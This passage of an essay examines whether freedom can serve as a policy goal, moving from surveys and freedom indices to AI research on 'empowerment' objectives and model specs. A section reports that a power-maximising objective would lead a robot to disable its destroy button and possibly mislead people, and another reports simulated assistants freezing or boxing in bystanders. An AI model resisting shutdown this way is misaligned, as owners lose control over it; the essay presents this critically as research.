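FrameWorks calls these early results a "backfire", a word that reflects its own aims. A Republican who left the survey more convinced of the case for small government had not necessarily misunderstood anything. FrameWorks also warns that an effect seen in a single survey may fade if people hear the message often. Freedom's one advantage over fairness and stability, the other two values tested, was that it more readily persuaded people that they could change things together.

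These studies suggest that people apply the word "freedom" to fewer policies than logic allows. The tax does free Ben to leave the shop with a coat, but an American conservative who hears "freedom" may think first of Ann and the tax office, and she will then like the tax less. A campaigner therefore cannot win support for just any policy by saying that it expands freedom. She can use the word for a policy that resembles what her listeners already mean by it, such as a cash payment with no conditions, or she can explain at some length how the policy removes an obstacle. The explanation helps her cause and also makes her claim easier to check.

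None of this shows that freedom can guide policy after all. Listeners who resist the claim about Ben because they are used to thinking about Ann have also left someone out.

### Freedom and equality as a map of politics

The psychologist Milton Rokeach asked people to rank eighteen terminal values. In *The Nature of Human Values* (1973), he argued that the ranks of just two, freedom and equality, were enough to tell the main ideologies apart.

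| | Ranks equality high | Ranks equality low |
|---|---|---|
| **Ranks freedom high** | Socialism | Capitalism |
| **Ranks freedom low** | Communism | Fascism |

His best evidence was a count of references to each value in writings by socialists, Lenin, Hitler, and the American conservative Barry Goldwater, and the counts fitted the table. But authors choose their words to persuade, and counting references doesn't show whether two authors who praise freedom mean the same thing by it.

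The model did less well with voters. Raymond Cochrane, Michael Billig and Michael Hogg tested it in Britain in 1979 and found that people's ranking of equality helped distinguish supporters of different parties, but their ranking of freedom did not. Rokeach had found something similar among Americans. This may be because nearly everyone in these countries ranks freedom high, which leaves little variation that could explain party support. FrameWorks likewise reports that Americans consistently rank freedom among their most important values, and Little and Labrador might well have given it the same rank.

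If so, we learn less about how a politician will vote on a tax or a vaccine bill from knowing that she ranks freedom first than from knowing where she ranks equality. This is some evidence for the objection, though it comes from stable democracies, where few voters or candidates want to abolish elections. Fascists and communists are in the bottom row of Rokeach's table, and a voter choosing between one of them and a liberal party would learn a lot from how much each valued freedom.

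### Indices of freedom

Several organisations publish scores for how free a country is, or for how much a bill would add to freedom. They have to decide in advance which people, obstacles and actions to count, so their scores are examples of claims about freedom with those details specified.

The Idaho Freedom Foundation, a campaign group for small government, scores bills in the state legislature for its Idaho Freedom Index. In *Senate Bill 1023*, Miller (2025) gave a rating of +1 to the bill that Governor Little later vetoed. The index rates bills partly on whether they violate or uphold constitutional protections, and it includes private property as an example. The bill protected people from vaccine requirements, but it also limited the conditions business owners could set on their own premises. A scorer who began with the owner could have deducted a point. The rating mostly reflects the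 choice to consider the patient before the owner, although it looks like a measurement of the bill.

Indices that rate freedom in whole countries, such as Freedom House's *Freedom in the World* and the Heritage Foundation's *Index of Economic Freedom*, disagree for the same reason.

| | *Freedom in the World* | *Index of Economic Freedom* |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Elections, speech, assembly, courts and personal rights | Property, trade, taxes, regulation and public spending |
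| Weights | 40 points for political rights, 60 for civil liberties | Twelve components with equal weight |
| Singapore | Only partly free | At or near the top for many years |
| Effect of taxing Ann to pay Ben | None directly | Lower scores for taxes and public spending |

Singapore has low taxes and open trade, and its government restricts protest and the press. Neither organisation is wrong about the facts, but they look at different actions, and Heritage at least specifies economic freedom in its title. Either score becomes misleading when a politician quotes it as a measure of freedom as a whole.

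One might combine the two kinds of score. Suppose one country scores 90 for economic freedom and 40 for political freedom, and another scores 60 and 80. If economic freedom has a weight of *w*, between 0 and 1, and political freedom has the rest, the totals are:

- first country: 90*w* + 40(1 − *w*) = 40 + 50*w*
- second country: 60*w* + 80(1 − *w*) = 80 − 20*w*

The totals are equal when 70*w* = 40, so *w* is about 0.57. The first country is freer if the weight is higher than that, and the second is freer if it is lower. An even split is also a choice of weight, even though it looks neutral, and here it gives the second country the higher total.

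Comparisons of one country over time are less sensitive to these choices, at least when most of its scores move the same way. Hendrix and Jahangir report that Freedom House found a decline in global internet freedom for the sixteenth year running, and that only 9.1 per cent of internet users live in countries it rates as free. Only an unusual weighting would count Iran's year of shutdowns as an improvement. A government could use such an index to help judge whether its country was becoming freer, even if it rejected the organisation's ranking of countries.

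### What a goal would have to state

An official could not apply the Idaho Medical Freedom Act from its title alone, but its subsections are much more precise. They name the worker, the customer and the ticket holder, specify what the employer, shop or venue may not demand, and list exceptions, including organisations that receive certain federal health funds and jobs that involve travel to countries with their own vaccine rules. The argument between Little and the legislature also became easier to settle once it was about whether a school could send home a child with measles, because they could resolve that by changing a clause, which they could not have done with a general disagreement about freedom.

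A government that wants to expand freedom should therefore answer at least six questions before it starts.

1. **Whose freedom?** The goal should say whether it covers citizens, residents, children or companies, and whether it counts people one by one or as groups.
2. **Freedom from what?** The answer might include laws, employers, threats from other users, lack of money, or disease. This largely settles which definition of freedom the government is using.
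3. **Freedom to do what?** A list of actions makes the goal easier to test but may miss actions that nobody thought of.
4. **Compared with what?** The baseline might be last year's law, the law of another country, or what would happen without the policy.
5. **With what weights?** Somebody has to say how much each action counts, and whether a gain for a person with few options counts for more.
6. **Within what limits?** These are the losses that no gain in freedom elsewhere can justify, and the other goals, such as safety, that the government will not give up.

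The fourth question is easy to overlook. Suppose a tax took 1,500 from Ann last year and gave it to Ben, and a new law cuts the amount to 1,000. The law leaves Ann 500 better off and Ben 500 worse off than last year, but it leaves Ann 1,000 worse off and Ben 1,000 better off than if there were no tax. A minister could truthfully claim to have expanded Ann's freedom compared with last year and Ben's compared with no tax. Little also relied on a baseline when he defended his veto by saying that Idaho already had the freest laws in the country on personal medical decisions.

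The Idaho Act also shows how much a limit can matter. Under the Act, nobody may exclude a healthy person during an outbreak because of vaccination status. A child with measles can infect others for several days before the rash appears, so a school may be able to send her home only after she has exposed her class. The parents Little had in mind got part of what he wanted for them. The Act gives priority to the unvaccinated child who seems well, in words a head teacher can follow.

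Now take the original tax, with no earlier payment, and suppose again that Ann has 10,000 a year and Ben has 1,000. A town might adopt this goal:

- *Whose:* adults with less than 5,000 a year.
- *From what:* refusal by sellers because they cannot pay.
- *To do what:* eat properly, dress for winter, see a dentist, and visit family.
- *Compared with:* this year's law.
- *Weights:* one point for each of the four that a person can afford over the year.
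- *Limits:* nobody loses more than a tenth of her income, and nobody loses the vote or access to the courts.

Suppose Ben can afford food and clothes now and could afford all four things with the extra 1,000. His score rises from 2 to 4. Ann loses exactly a tenth of her income, so the law passes. A tax of 1,500 would fail, however much it helped Ben. An official could reach these results with a price list and the tax records, without forming any view about justice.

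Ann's friends could write a different goal. It might cover all adults, count only taxes as obstacles, count only the spending of money that people have earned, and give one point per unit. The tax would then score −1,000, because Ben did not earn what he receives. This goal is as usable as the first. The two sides can now see that they disagree about whether a seller's refusal counts as an obstacle and whether unearned money counts at all, and can argue about both.

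The critic will say that both goals depend on values other than freedom, since the town chose the dentist out of concern for need and excluded Ben's money because of a belief about desert. That seems right, and it supports step 4 of the objection. But if the town settles its six answers before anyone proposes a law, a minister can't later choose the person or the baseline to suit the law he already wanted. The town will sometimes find that its answers were bad, and it should be able to change them openly.

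A list like the town's can also miss differences in freedom. If the state gave Ben a parcel of the four things instead of the cash, and the town counted them as things he can afford, he would score 4 either way, although the cash leaves him more options. The town could add a fifth point for money a person can spend as he likes. Ben would then score 5 with the cash and 4 with the parcel, but the extra point would have nothing to do with what he needs.

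## Freedom as a goal for AI systems

The designers of an AI system meant to expand freedom have to decide in advance whose freedom they mean, because the system needs either a formula it can compute or an instruction it can read. A minister who promises to expand freedom can put off that decision until there is a bill to consider. Researchers have built assistants that follow a formula for how much control a person has over what happens next, and AI companies have put the words "freedom" and "autonomy" into the documents that describe how their models should behave.

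### Empowerment, measured in bits

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called empowerment. It is high when a person's actions make a great difference to what happens, and low when much the same thing happens whatever she does. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, give the definition roughly as follows:

- empowerment in situation *s* = the maximum of I(A; S′ | *s*)

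Here A is the sequence of actions a person takes over a fixed number of steps, and S′ is the state of the world at the end. I is the mutual information between them, which measures how much we learn about the final state by finding out what she did. The maximum is over all the ways she might choose among her actions, including choosing at random. Mutual information is a difference between two uncertainties:

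- I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H(S′) is our uncertainty about the final state before we know what she did, and H(S′ | A) is what remains once we know. We measure both in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about one toss of a fair coin, and eight equally likely outcomes give log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

Suppose a woman gets into a lift in a building with eight floors and presses one of eight buttons at random. If the lift works, our uncertainty about where she will get out is 3 bits before we know which button she pressed and 0 afterwards, so her empowerment is 3 − 0 = 3 bits. If the lift is broken and takes her to a random floor whatever she presses, knowing the button leaves our uncertainty at 3 bits, so her empowerment is 3 − 3 = 0. She might still arrive at any of the eight floors, but she has no control over which. Empowerment reflects this loss of control, which is an advantage over counting the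 places where someone might end up.

Now suppose the building's software records only whether she is on the lower four floors or the upper four. There are then two states, so her empowerment in the working lift is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, even though neither she nor the lift has changed.

| What the designer chooses | Setting | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| States | Each floor counts as different | 3 bits |
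| States | Only the lower and upper halves count as different | 1 bit |
| Time span | Long enough to reach any of the eight floors | 3 bits |
| Time span | Long enough to reach only two of them | 1 bit |
| Person | A tenant whose card works on every floor | 3 bits |
| Person | A visitor whose card works on one floor | 0 bits |

When there is no noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states a person can reach, so it ranks her situations as Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule does. It therefore has the same problem with splitting one option into three, except that how to split options is now a decision about software. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the designer picks the number of steps.

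The formula does prevent some easy ways of inflating the number of options. In an example from Du and colleagues, a robot operates four doors around a person. Door A is too small for her, and door D leads to the same place as door C, so opening all four would give her no more empowerment than opening B and C. But this result depends on the designer's decision to count only where she ends up. She may also care which door she uses, for example if door D lets her avoid someone waiting behind door C.

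### Helping without guessing

AI assistants usually infer a person's goal from her actions and then help her achieve it. Du and colleagues wanted to avoid inferring goals, because people often act in ways that mislead the assistant and because the true goal may not be among the candidates it considers. They also preferred help that lets the person act for herself. If heavy objects block a hallway, for example, they would rather have a robot move the objects so that she can walk through than carry her past them.

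Their first experiment used a simulated person on a grid, with blocks too heavy for her to move. The assistant could move the blocks but could not see her goal. In the harder version, she started in the centre with a block on each side. The table gives the results of 100 trials for each assistant and the average number of steps in successful trials.

| Assistant | Reached the goal | Steps |
|---|---|---|
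| Chooses between two possible goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Chooses between two possible goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treats every space as a possible goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Increases her empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistants that guessed her goal sometimes put a block on top of it because they were unsure where she was going. She then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence about what she wanted, so neither of them moved again. The assistant that increased her empowerment did not get stuck this way, but she took nearly twice as many steps with it as with an assistant that knew the two possible goals. Guessing is better when the assistant has a short, correct list of goals.

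Du and colleagues then asked 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a difficult video game in which the player lands a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could change the player's commands. Computing true empowerment would have been too slow, so they substituted a measure of how widely the end points were spread across ten random flights simulated from the current position. Players landed successfully 17 per cent of the time with an ordinary copilot and 33 per cent with one that also received a bonus for a wider spread. They rated their control higher on average with the second copilot, at 4.7 out of 7 against 3.6, but the difference was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of questions.

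The copilot did not pursue empowerment alone. Its reward was:

- the ordinary reward, mostly for landing + *c* × the empowerment bonus

The researchers tried values of *c* from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots, and 0.001 worked best. When *c* was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, and could prevent the craft from landing at all. A craft in steady flight can still reach many places, and it loses those options when it lands, so a system that gives too much weight to keeping options open will tend to avoid landing. Landing was the purpose of the flight, and the researchers used successful landings to decide how much weight to give freedom, as a critic of freedom as an independent value would have predicted.

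Random simulated flights work poorly in more complicated settings. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to estimate how much knowing a person's current action helps predict states further in the future. In a version of the block puzzle with more obstacles, their assistant earned much higher rewards than Du and colleagues' method, which did worse than an assistant acting at random. In a cramped kitchen in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen, the team scored about 91 with the new assistant, 69 with a random one and 5 with the older method. The human cook was a program that imitated human play, and the researchers did not test the assistant with real people.

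They also proved that, under certain conditions, a person's empowerment sets a minimum for how well she does on average across the goals she might have. One condition is that those goals are spread evenly over all possible states of the world, so that in a kitchen she is as likely to want the onions on the floor as in the soup. The theorem gives a precise sense in which increasing a person's empowerment helps her get whatever she turns out to want. But real people are more likely to want some states than others, and an assistant that knew which ones could do better.

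### What happens to options nobody uses

Myers and colleagues changed the definition of empowerment to make it easier to estimate. Klyubin's version measures how much difference a person's actions *could* make if she chose among them in the most informative way. The new version, called effective empowerment, measures how much difference her actions make given how she and the assistant actually behave.

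This adjustment matters for Clara, who is certain to become a nurse whether twenty careers are open to her or only one. On Klyubin's definition, assuming that each career leads to a different state, she has log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits with all twenty open and log₂ 1 = 0 bits with only nursing. On the new definition she has 0 bits in both cases, because we already know what she will do and so learn nothing about the future by watching her do it.

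An assistant that maximised effective empowerment could therefore close the other nineteen careers without lowering its score. Anyone who thinks Clara is worse off with one career should prefer the original definition, though the new one might satisfy those who think she has lost nothing. Myers and colleagues chose the new definition because they had data only on how people behaved, and they do not defend it as a view about Clara. In practice an assistant would seldom be completely certain what a person will do, so the two measures would differ less sharply, but the more predictable the person is, the less reason the assistant has to protect the alternatives she ignores.

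Myers and colleagues raise another difficulty themselves. A couple who have a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, and nobody wants an assistant that tries to stop people from having children. One could reply that a child also makes many things possible, such as teaching somebody to swim. Whether parenthood raises or lowers the parents' empowerment then depends on which states the designer listed and how far ahead the assistant looks. Even if the most careful count showed that a child would lower their empowerment, the couple would have every right to ignore it, because people often use their freedom to commit themselves to something.

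### A coding assistant that knows when to stop

More recent work has moved from grids to language models. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) studies assistants that help programmers by suggesting the next piece of code. Such assistants often begin a large block well, then make a wrong assumption that the programmer has to find and undo. Ellis and colleagues wanted theirs to write the routine parts and leave the decisions to the programmer.

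Their training method has four steps:

1. Take a finished program and cut it off at a random point.
2. Ask a language model how likely each possible length of the original continuation is, given the text so far.
3. Keep the longest continuation whose probability stays above a threshold.
4. Train the assistant to suggest that much and then stop.

The reasoning is that predictable text carries little information about what the program will become, so a programmer who types it exercises hardly any control. If the assistant types it for her, she sooner reaches a point where her choice matters.

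A language model standing in for a human programmer wrote the training programs. In tests, the method nearly tripled the rate at which a simulated programmer solved hard problems, on average, compared with ordinary training on the same programs. Eighteen real programmers then tried the new assistant and a comparison assistant without knowing which was which, and 78 per cent said they preferred the new one. The programmers accepted 8.1 per cent of its suggestions and 6.2 per cent of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from it. It also interrupted them less, making about 208 suggestions per person against 333. All the problems came from programming competitions and differ from most professional programming work.

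The threshold determines which choices are left to the person. The simulations kept only continuations with a probability of at least about 0.8. The experiment with real people used a setting that corresponds to about 0.06, because participants in a pilot study tended to prefer it. That is a reasonable way to design a product, but it bases the machine's stopping point on people's satisfaction rather than their control. The experiment's reported results don't measure how many different programs people could have written, or whether the suggestions nudged them towards the same few solutions.

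The method also assumes that a person will not mind losing an obvious choice. This is usually true of closing a bracket. It would be less true if a letter-writing assistant filled in "Yours faithfully" for someone who had signed off that way for thirty years and was thinking about changing. She could still reject the suggestion, as the programmer always can in this system, because the assistant makes one continuation easier and leaves the others open.

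### When help for one person costs another

These assistants serve one person. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, asked what happens to someone else in the same space. In one of their examples, a scheduling assistant keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which can make her colleagues' work harder even if the assistant doesn't know they exist.

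They built a set of small simulated worlds, each a grid of five squares by five with walls and boxes. A user and a bystander walked towards their own goals, which moved whenever they reached them. The assistant could move boxes and learned to help the user. To find out whether it harmed the bystander, the researchers compared two totals over the whole run:

- loss = the bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant − her empowerment with the trained assistant

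If the loss is greater than zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander. The experiment covered 100 random layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and two training methods. The table shows how often the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
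| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

None of the assistants was told to harm the bystander. One pushed boxes towards her goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the run. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it. An assistant that could freeze people froze the bystander whenever she tried to move near the user. The researchers suspect that an assistant trying to infer the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as noise and removes that noise, while one that increases the user's empowerment already expects other people to move at random.

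An assistant trained to increase one person's freedom sometimes did less harm to others than one trained to advance her goals, especially when the assistant was powerful. It still reduced the bystander's empowerment in more than a quarter of the layouts. A salesman could truthfully say that every one of these assistants was trained to help its user, just as Ben's friends can truthfully say that the tax lets him buy a coat.

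The results also depend on the reference assistant, which in these experiments acted at random. In one layout the bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box. The trained assistant could have moved the box but learned to leave it there, because the user never needed to enter that corner. Yang and colleagues describe this as disempowerment by omission. The bystander was worse off than with a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the box by accident, but presumably no worse off than with no assistant at all. A designer who thinks that machines should avoid doing harm but need not rescue anyone would use having no assistant as the reference.

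The obvious remedy is to count both people, so Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment and tested it in 110 layouts. The ordinary assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The new one increased her empowerment in 52 per cent of those cases and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached significantly fewer goals as a result. The researchers had given the two people equal weight, and they note that there is no ground truth about whom to prioritise. One might want the hospital's robots to weigh everyone equally, but it would be odd to buy an assistant that gave its owner no more weight than a stranger.

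### Adding up everybody's power

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and the independent researcher Ram Potham have tried to design an objective for an AI system that affects many people at once. They set out a first version in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and derived a revised one from explicit axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). The objective is based on what they call power, the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals.

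They objected to Klyubin's measure partly because it never mentions goals and partly because it treats people as if they made no mistakes. Their own measure begins with a list of goals that a person might have. For each goal, the system estimates the probability *C* that she would attain it if she wanted to, allowing for her errors and for what other people do, with a discount for delay. Her power is then:

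- *I* = log₂ of the sum of *C*^*ζ* over all the goals

*ζ* (zeta) is a number greater than 1 that makes reliable options count for more, and the paper's suggested value is 2. With *ζ* = 2, someone who can choose between two goals and be sure of attaining either has log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit of power. Someone with four goals, each of which she would attain with probability 1/2, has log₂(4 × 1/4) = 0 bits. If she is sure to attain whichever of *k* goals she picks, her power is log₂ *k*, as in the working lift.

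To combine different people's power, the 2026 version uses this formula:

- *P* = −log₂ of the sum of 2^(−*ξI*) over all the people

The number *ξ* (xi) sets how strongly the system penalizes inequality. If *ξ* is 1 and everyone's options are certain, the sum is calculated by dividing 1 by the number of goals each person can attain, then adding the results. A smaller sum means more power in total.

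To apply this to the tax, suppose that each 1,000 a person has lets her attain one more goal for certain. The tax then takes Ann from 10 goals to 9 and Ben from 1 to 2.

- before the tax: 1/10 + 1/1 = 1.1, so *P* ≈ −0.14
- after the tax: 1/9 + 1/2 ≈ 0.61, so *P* ≈ 0.71

The tax increases the total, even though the number of attainable goals is 11 both before and after. The total rises because the formula gives far more weight to an extra goal when a person has only one, and Heitzig and Potham designed it to do so. Their paper states each axiom and usually gives a reason for it, and several of the axioms are plainly judgements about what matters.

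| Choice | Effect | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all the listed goals alike | Being able to see a dentist counts the same as being able to stand in a particular corner | People's goals change, and nobody can reliably infer them from behaviour |
| Prefer reliable options | Two certainties count for more than four coin tosses | The system should have a reason to reduce uncertainty |
| Dislike inequality between people | Moving power from a strong person to a weak one raises the total | An AI system should not concentrate power in the hands of a few |
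| Limit what one person's gain can justify | Some losses are too great for any gain to an equally powerful person to make up | Everyone should keep some minimal individual rights |
| Dislike inequality over time | A period with very few options is hard to make up for later | The system should not trade present power against later power too freely |
| Maximise only softly | The system sometimes takes an action that scores slightly lower | The measure may leave out something important about power |

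A libertarian might reject the third row, and Ann's friends certainly would. A doctor might reject the first. Heitzig and Potham admit that their dislike of inequality may seem extreme. At one point the axioms allow several formulas, and they pick the simplest, calling the choice pragmatic. This openness seems right, because someone who dislikes one of the value judgements can see it, change it and work out what follows.

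The axioms can also have surprising results. Heitzig and Potham want to protect a person's last bit of choice, which she loses when she goes from two options to one. With *ξ* = 1, no gain to one other person who also has two options can make up for this loss. Before the change the sum is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, and afterwards it is 1/1 plus something, which is always worse. But suppose two other people gain:

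- before, with two options each: 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 = 1.5
- after, with one person at one option and the others at five: 1/1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4

The total has improved, so the system would take away the first person's last choice. The paper's theorem shows that the protection holds against *k* such people only if *k* is no more than 2^*ξ* − 1. Protecting one person against the gains of a thousand others would require a *ξ* of about 10. A designer therefore has to know how many people the system will affect to tell whether the right is safe. With a much larger *ξ*, the system would give almost no weight to anybody except those with the least power.

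### A robot that won't be switched off

Heitzig and Potham worked out how a system with this objective would behave in simple situations. One attractive result is that it would not give people too many options. Suppose a person chooses well but imperfectly, so that each extra menu item makes her more likely to pick the wrong one. With typical numbers (*ζ* = 2, and a value of 2 for how accurately she chooses), six options give her about 1.1 bits of power and twenty give her about 0.65. Klyubin's measure would be higher for twenty options than for six, and higher still for two hundred. The formula thus gives a definite answer to the old worry that an extra option can be a burden, but the answer depends on *ζ*. If *ζ* were 3, the best menu would have only about three items.

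The system would also check before acting on an order. If a person gives the wrong command one time in ten and a delay would do her little harm, it would ask her to confirm once and then obey. It would make promises about how it will respond, because people can plan better if they know what a button does. In a small simulation from the 2025 paper, a robot with no information about a person's goal learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock the door in her way and then step aside.

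Other results in the paper are less reassuring. In one example, a robot has a button that pauses it and another that destroys it, and it can disable either. For most parameter values, it disables the destroy button because its help makes people more powerful, so by its own measure, destroying it would permanently reduce their power. It leaves the pause button working unless it expects people to use the buttons too often or to lose too much power while it is paused.

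The redescription objection also applies to a robot that prevents its owners from destroying it. They lose an action they could have taken, yet someone could truthfully describe the same act, on the robot's measure, as preserving human power. Heitzig and Potham list this among the possible side effects, together with misleading people about one another's behaviour. They say it is not clear whether such effects are undesirable, since the system would cause them only when they increased total power. Many readers will conclude instead that a measure of human power is flawed if it favours a machine its owners cannot destroy. A republican would object that people who cannot get rid of a powerful assistant are at its mercy, however many goals it helps them attain.

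The designer could add a rule that the button must always work. The rule would be there because somebody judged that no gain in options could justify losing the button. A government's goal should also state limits of this kind.

The system also needs a model of the world to compute any of this. Heitzig and Potham warn that errors in how finely the model divides up the world, or in the choice of possible goals, could produce models that are convenient but inaccurate and so lead to wishful thinking. They also leave open who counts as human in very large applications, and they call for independent experts to attack the whole approach. Parliament can contradict a minister who picks a flattering description of a policy, but a system that has learned a flattering model may have no other model to compare it with.

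### Freedom in a written principle

The makers of language models describe the behaviour they want in ordinary words. In 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a list of principles for training in which a model compares two answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. Under one principle, based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, the model was to pick the answer that most supports "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood".

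Suppose Ben's landlord asks a model whose goal is to expand freedom how to evict him. The model could explain the eviction procedure, which lets the landlord do as he likes with his flat, or the notice Ben is entitled to, which lets Ben stay a little longer. Either answer could be described as expanding freedom, because the principle doesn't specify whose freedom counts, which obstacles to remove or what people should be free to do. It may still help rule out some answers, such as advice to lock Ben up.

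The much longer constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 is more specific. Under it, Claude should respect people's choices, including ones Claude would not make, and support their agency. If somebody wants help with something legal that is dangerous only to herself, Claude should weigh her welfare against her autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy. This fills MacCallum's three places fairly well. The person is the one asking, the obstacle is a paternalistic assistant, and the action is something within her own life. The landlord's request falls outside this guidance because Ben would bear the consequences. In that case, under the constitution, Claude should use judgement to weigh several values at once.

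The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec put freedom nearer the top. Their general principles include maximising helpfulness and freedom for users, alongside minimising harm and choosing sensible defaults. Freedom here mainly means being able to use and adapt the tool as one wishes. Both companies also let businesses that build products on their models restrict what the models will do for the public. A bank may want a chatbot that talks only about banking, which supports the bank's freedom to run its website but slightly reduces what its customers can do there. Each document therefore includes an order of priority among people, which helps settle conflicts that an appeal to freedom alone could not.

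There is some evidence that models apply such documents differently. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models requests that forced a choice between two values, and found more than 70,000 on which the models' answers diverged substantially. Because the models were trained differently, this alone doesn't show that they interpret the same words differently. In a more direct test, several models judged whether the same answers complied with OpenAI's document, and they agreed only moderately. Human judges disagree about constitutions too, but a court eventually publishes a ruling that later courts follow, whereas a model's interpretation of "autonomy" in one conversation usually doesn't bind later ones.

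One proposal is to replace value words with descriptions of what people pay attention to. Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman (2024), in *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?*, used a chatbot to interview 500 Americans about how an AI model should respond to difficult requests. The interview turned each person's answer into a short card listing what they would pay attention to when making such a choice. Participants then judged which of two cards was wiser in a given situation.

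A card for someone advising a friend about leaving her job would not need the word "freedom". It might tell the adviser to look for:

- signs that somebody is pressing her to decide quickly
- options she has dismissed without finding out about them
- steps she could take now and reverse later

Two readers are more likely to agree about whether an answer attends to these things than about whether it supports freedom. The card also excludes some redescriptions, since nobody could use it to recommend a policy just because the policy frees a police officer to make arrests. The cards make a value more definite, but they don't settle a conflict between two people who hold it. Somebody still has to decide which cards apply to which situations, and the landlord and Ben might each choose a card that suits him.

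Heitzig and Potham raise a different objection, that an approach based on values in this richer sense seems to require a machine to understand much more about meaning than one that only tracks which states people can reach. They prefer the structural measure for that reason, though Heitzig also co-wrote a 2025 paper on richer models of value with Lowe, Edelman and Klingefjord. Language models already understand "pressing her to decide quickly" quite well, so the objection may be weaker for them than for a robot on a grid, although the grid has the advantage that one can check the arithmetic.

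### Keeping options open when goals are uncertain

All this work has a good defence that does not depend on freedom being valuable for its own sake. An AI system often doesn't know what people want, and a person who keeps her options can correct its mistakes.

Suppose an assistant is clearing out a woman's study and finds a pile of old papers. Shredding them would free up space worth 2 to her, and boxing them up would free up space worth 1. There is a one in twenty chance that she needs the papers, in which case shredding them would destroy something worth 50 to her.

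- shred: 2 − (1/20 × 50) = −0.5
- box: 1

The assistant should box the papers. Keeping the option matters here only because of what the assistant doesn't know, as with Clara's careers when nobody knew which one would suit her. A designer can accept this and still give the assistant a strong preference for keeping options open, because assistants are often wrong about what people want.

The safeguard can also work with a much cruder measure of freedom than a policy of expanding freedom needs. A woman who keeps her papers in a box can still shred them tomorrow, but she can't restore them once they are shredded. Apart from the space the box takes up, keeping the papers leaves her every option that shredding them would, and more, so the assistant doesn't have to decide how many options the papers amount to. Many of the worst things an AI system could do, such as deleting someone's only backup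 or locking her out of her own accounts, similarly remove many options and give her almost nothing in exchange.

Researchers have proposed several ways of making systems cautious in this sense. Some penalise a system for making states unreachable, and others for reducing its own ability to achieve a range of other aims. As Heitzig and Potham point out, these methods measure what a system's actions rule out for the system itself, not what people can do. Yang and colleagues add that a state can remain reachable after a person has lost her influence over it. For example, if a robot wheels a patient to the garden every afternoon at three regardless of what she says, she can still get there but has no say in when she goes.

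The safeguard is weaker where people's options conflict. If the woman shares the study with her brother, who has waited a year for space for his desk, keeping the box of papers preserves her options at his expense. The safeguard also fails when someone's goal is to close options, as a pilot does by landing or a couple may do by having a child. An assistant that always preserved options would get in the way of people who had made up their minds.

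Du and colleagues suggested combining the two kinds of help, and Heitzig and Potham describe a way to do it. The system would start by treating every possible goal as equally likely, then give more weight to the goals that a person's behaviour suggested. How quickly it learned and forgot would determine how much it protected her options and how much it helped with her plans. A copilot built like this would keep the craft steady while the player looked for the flags, then help her land once it was clear that she meant to.
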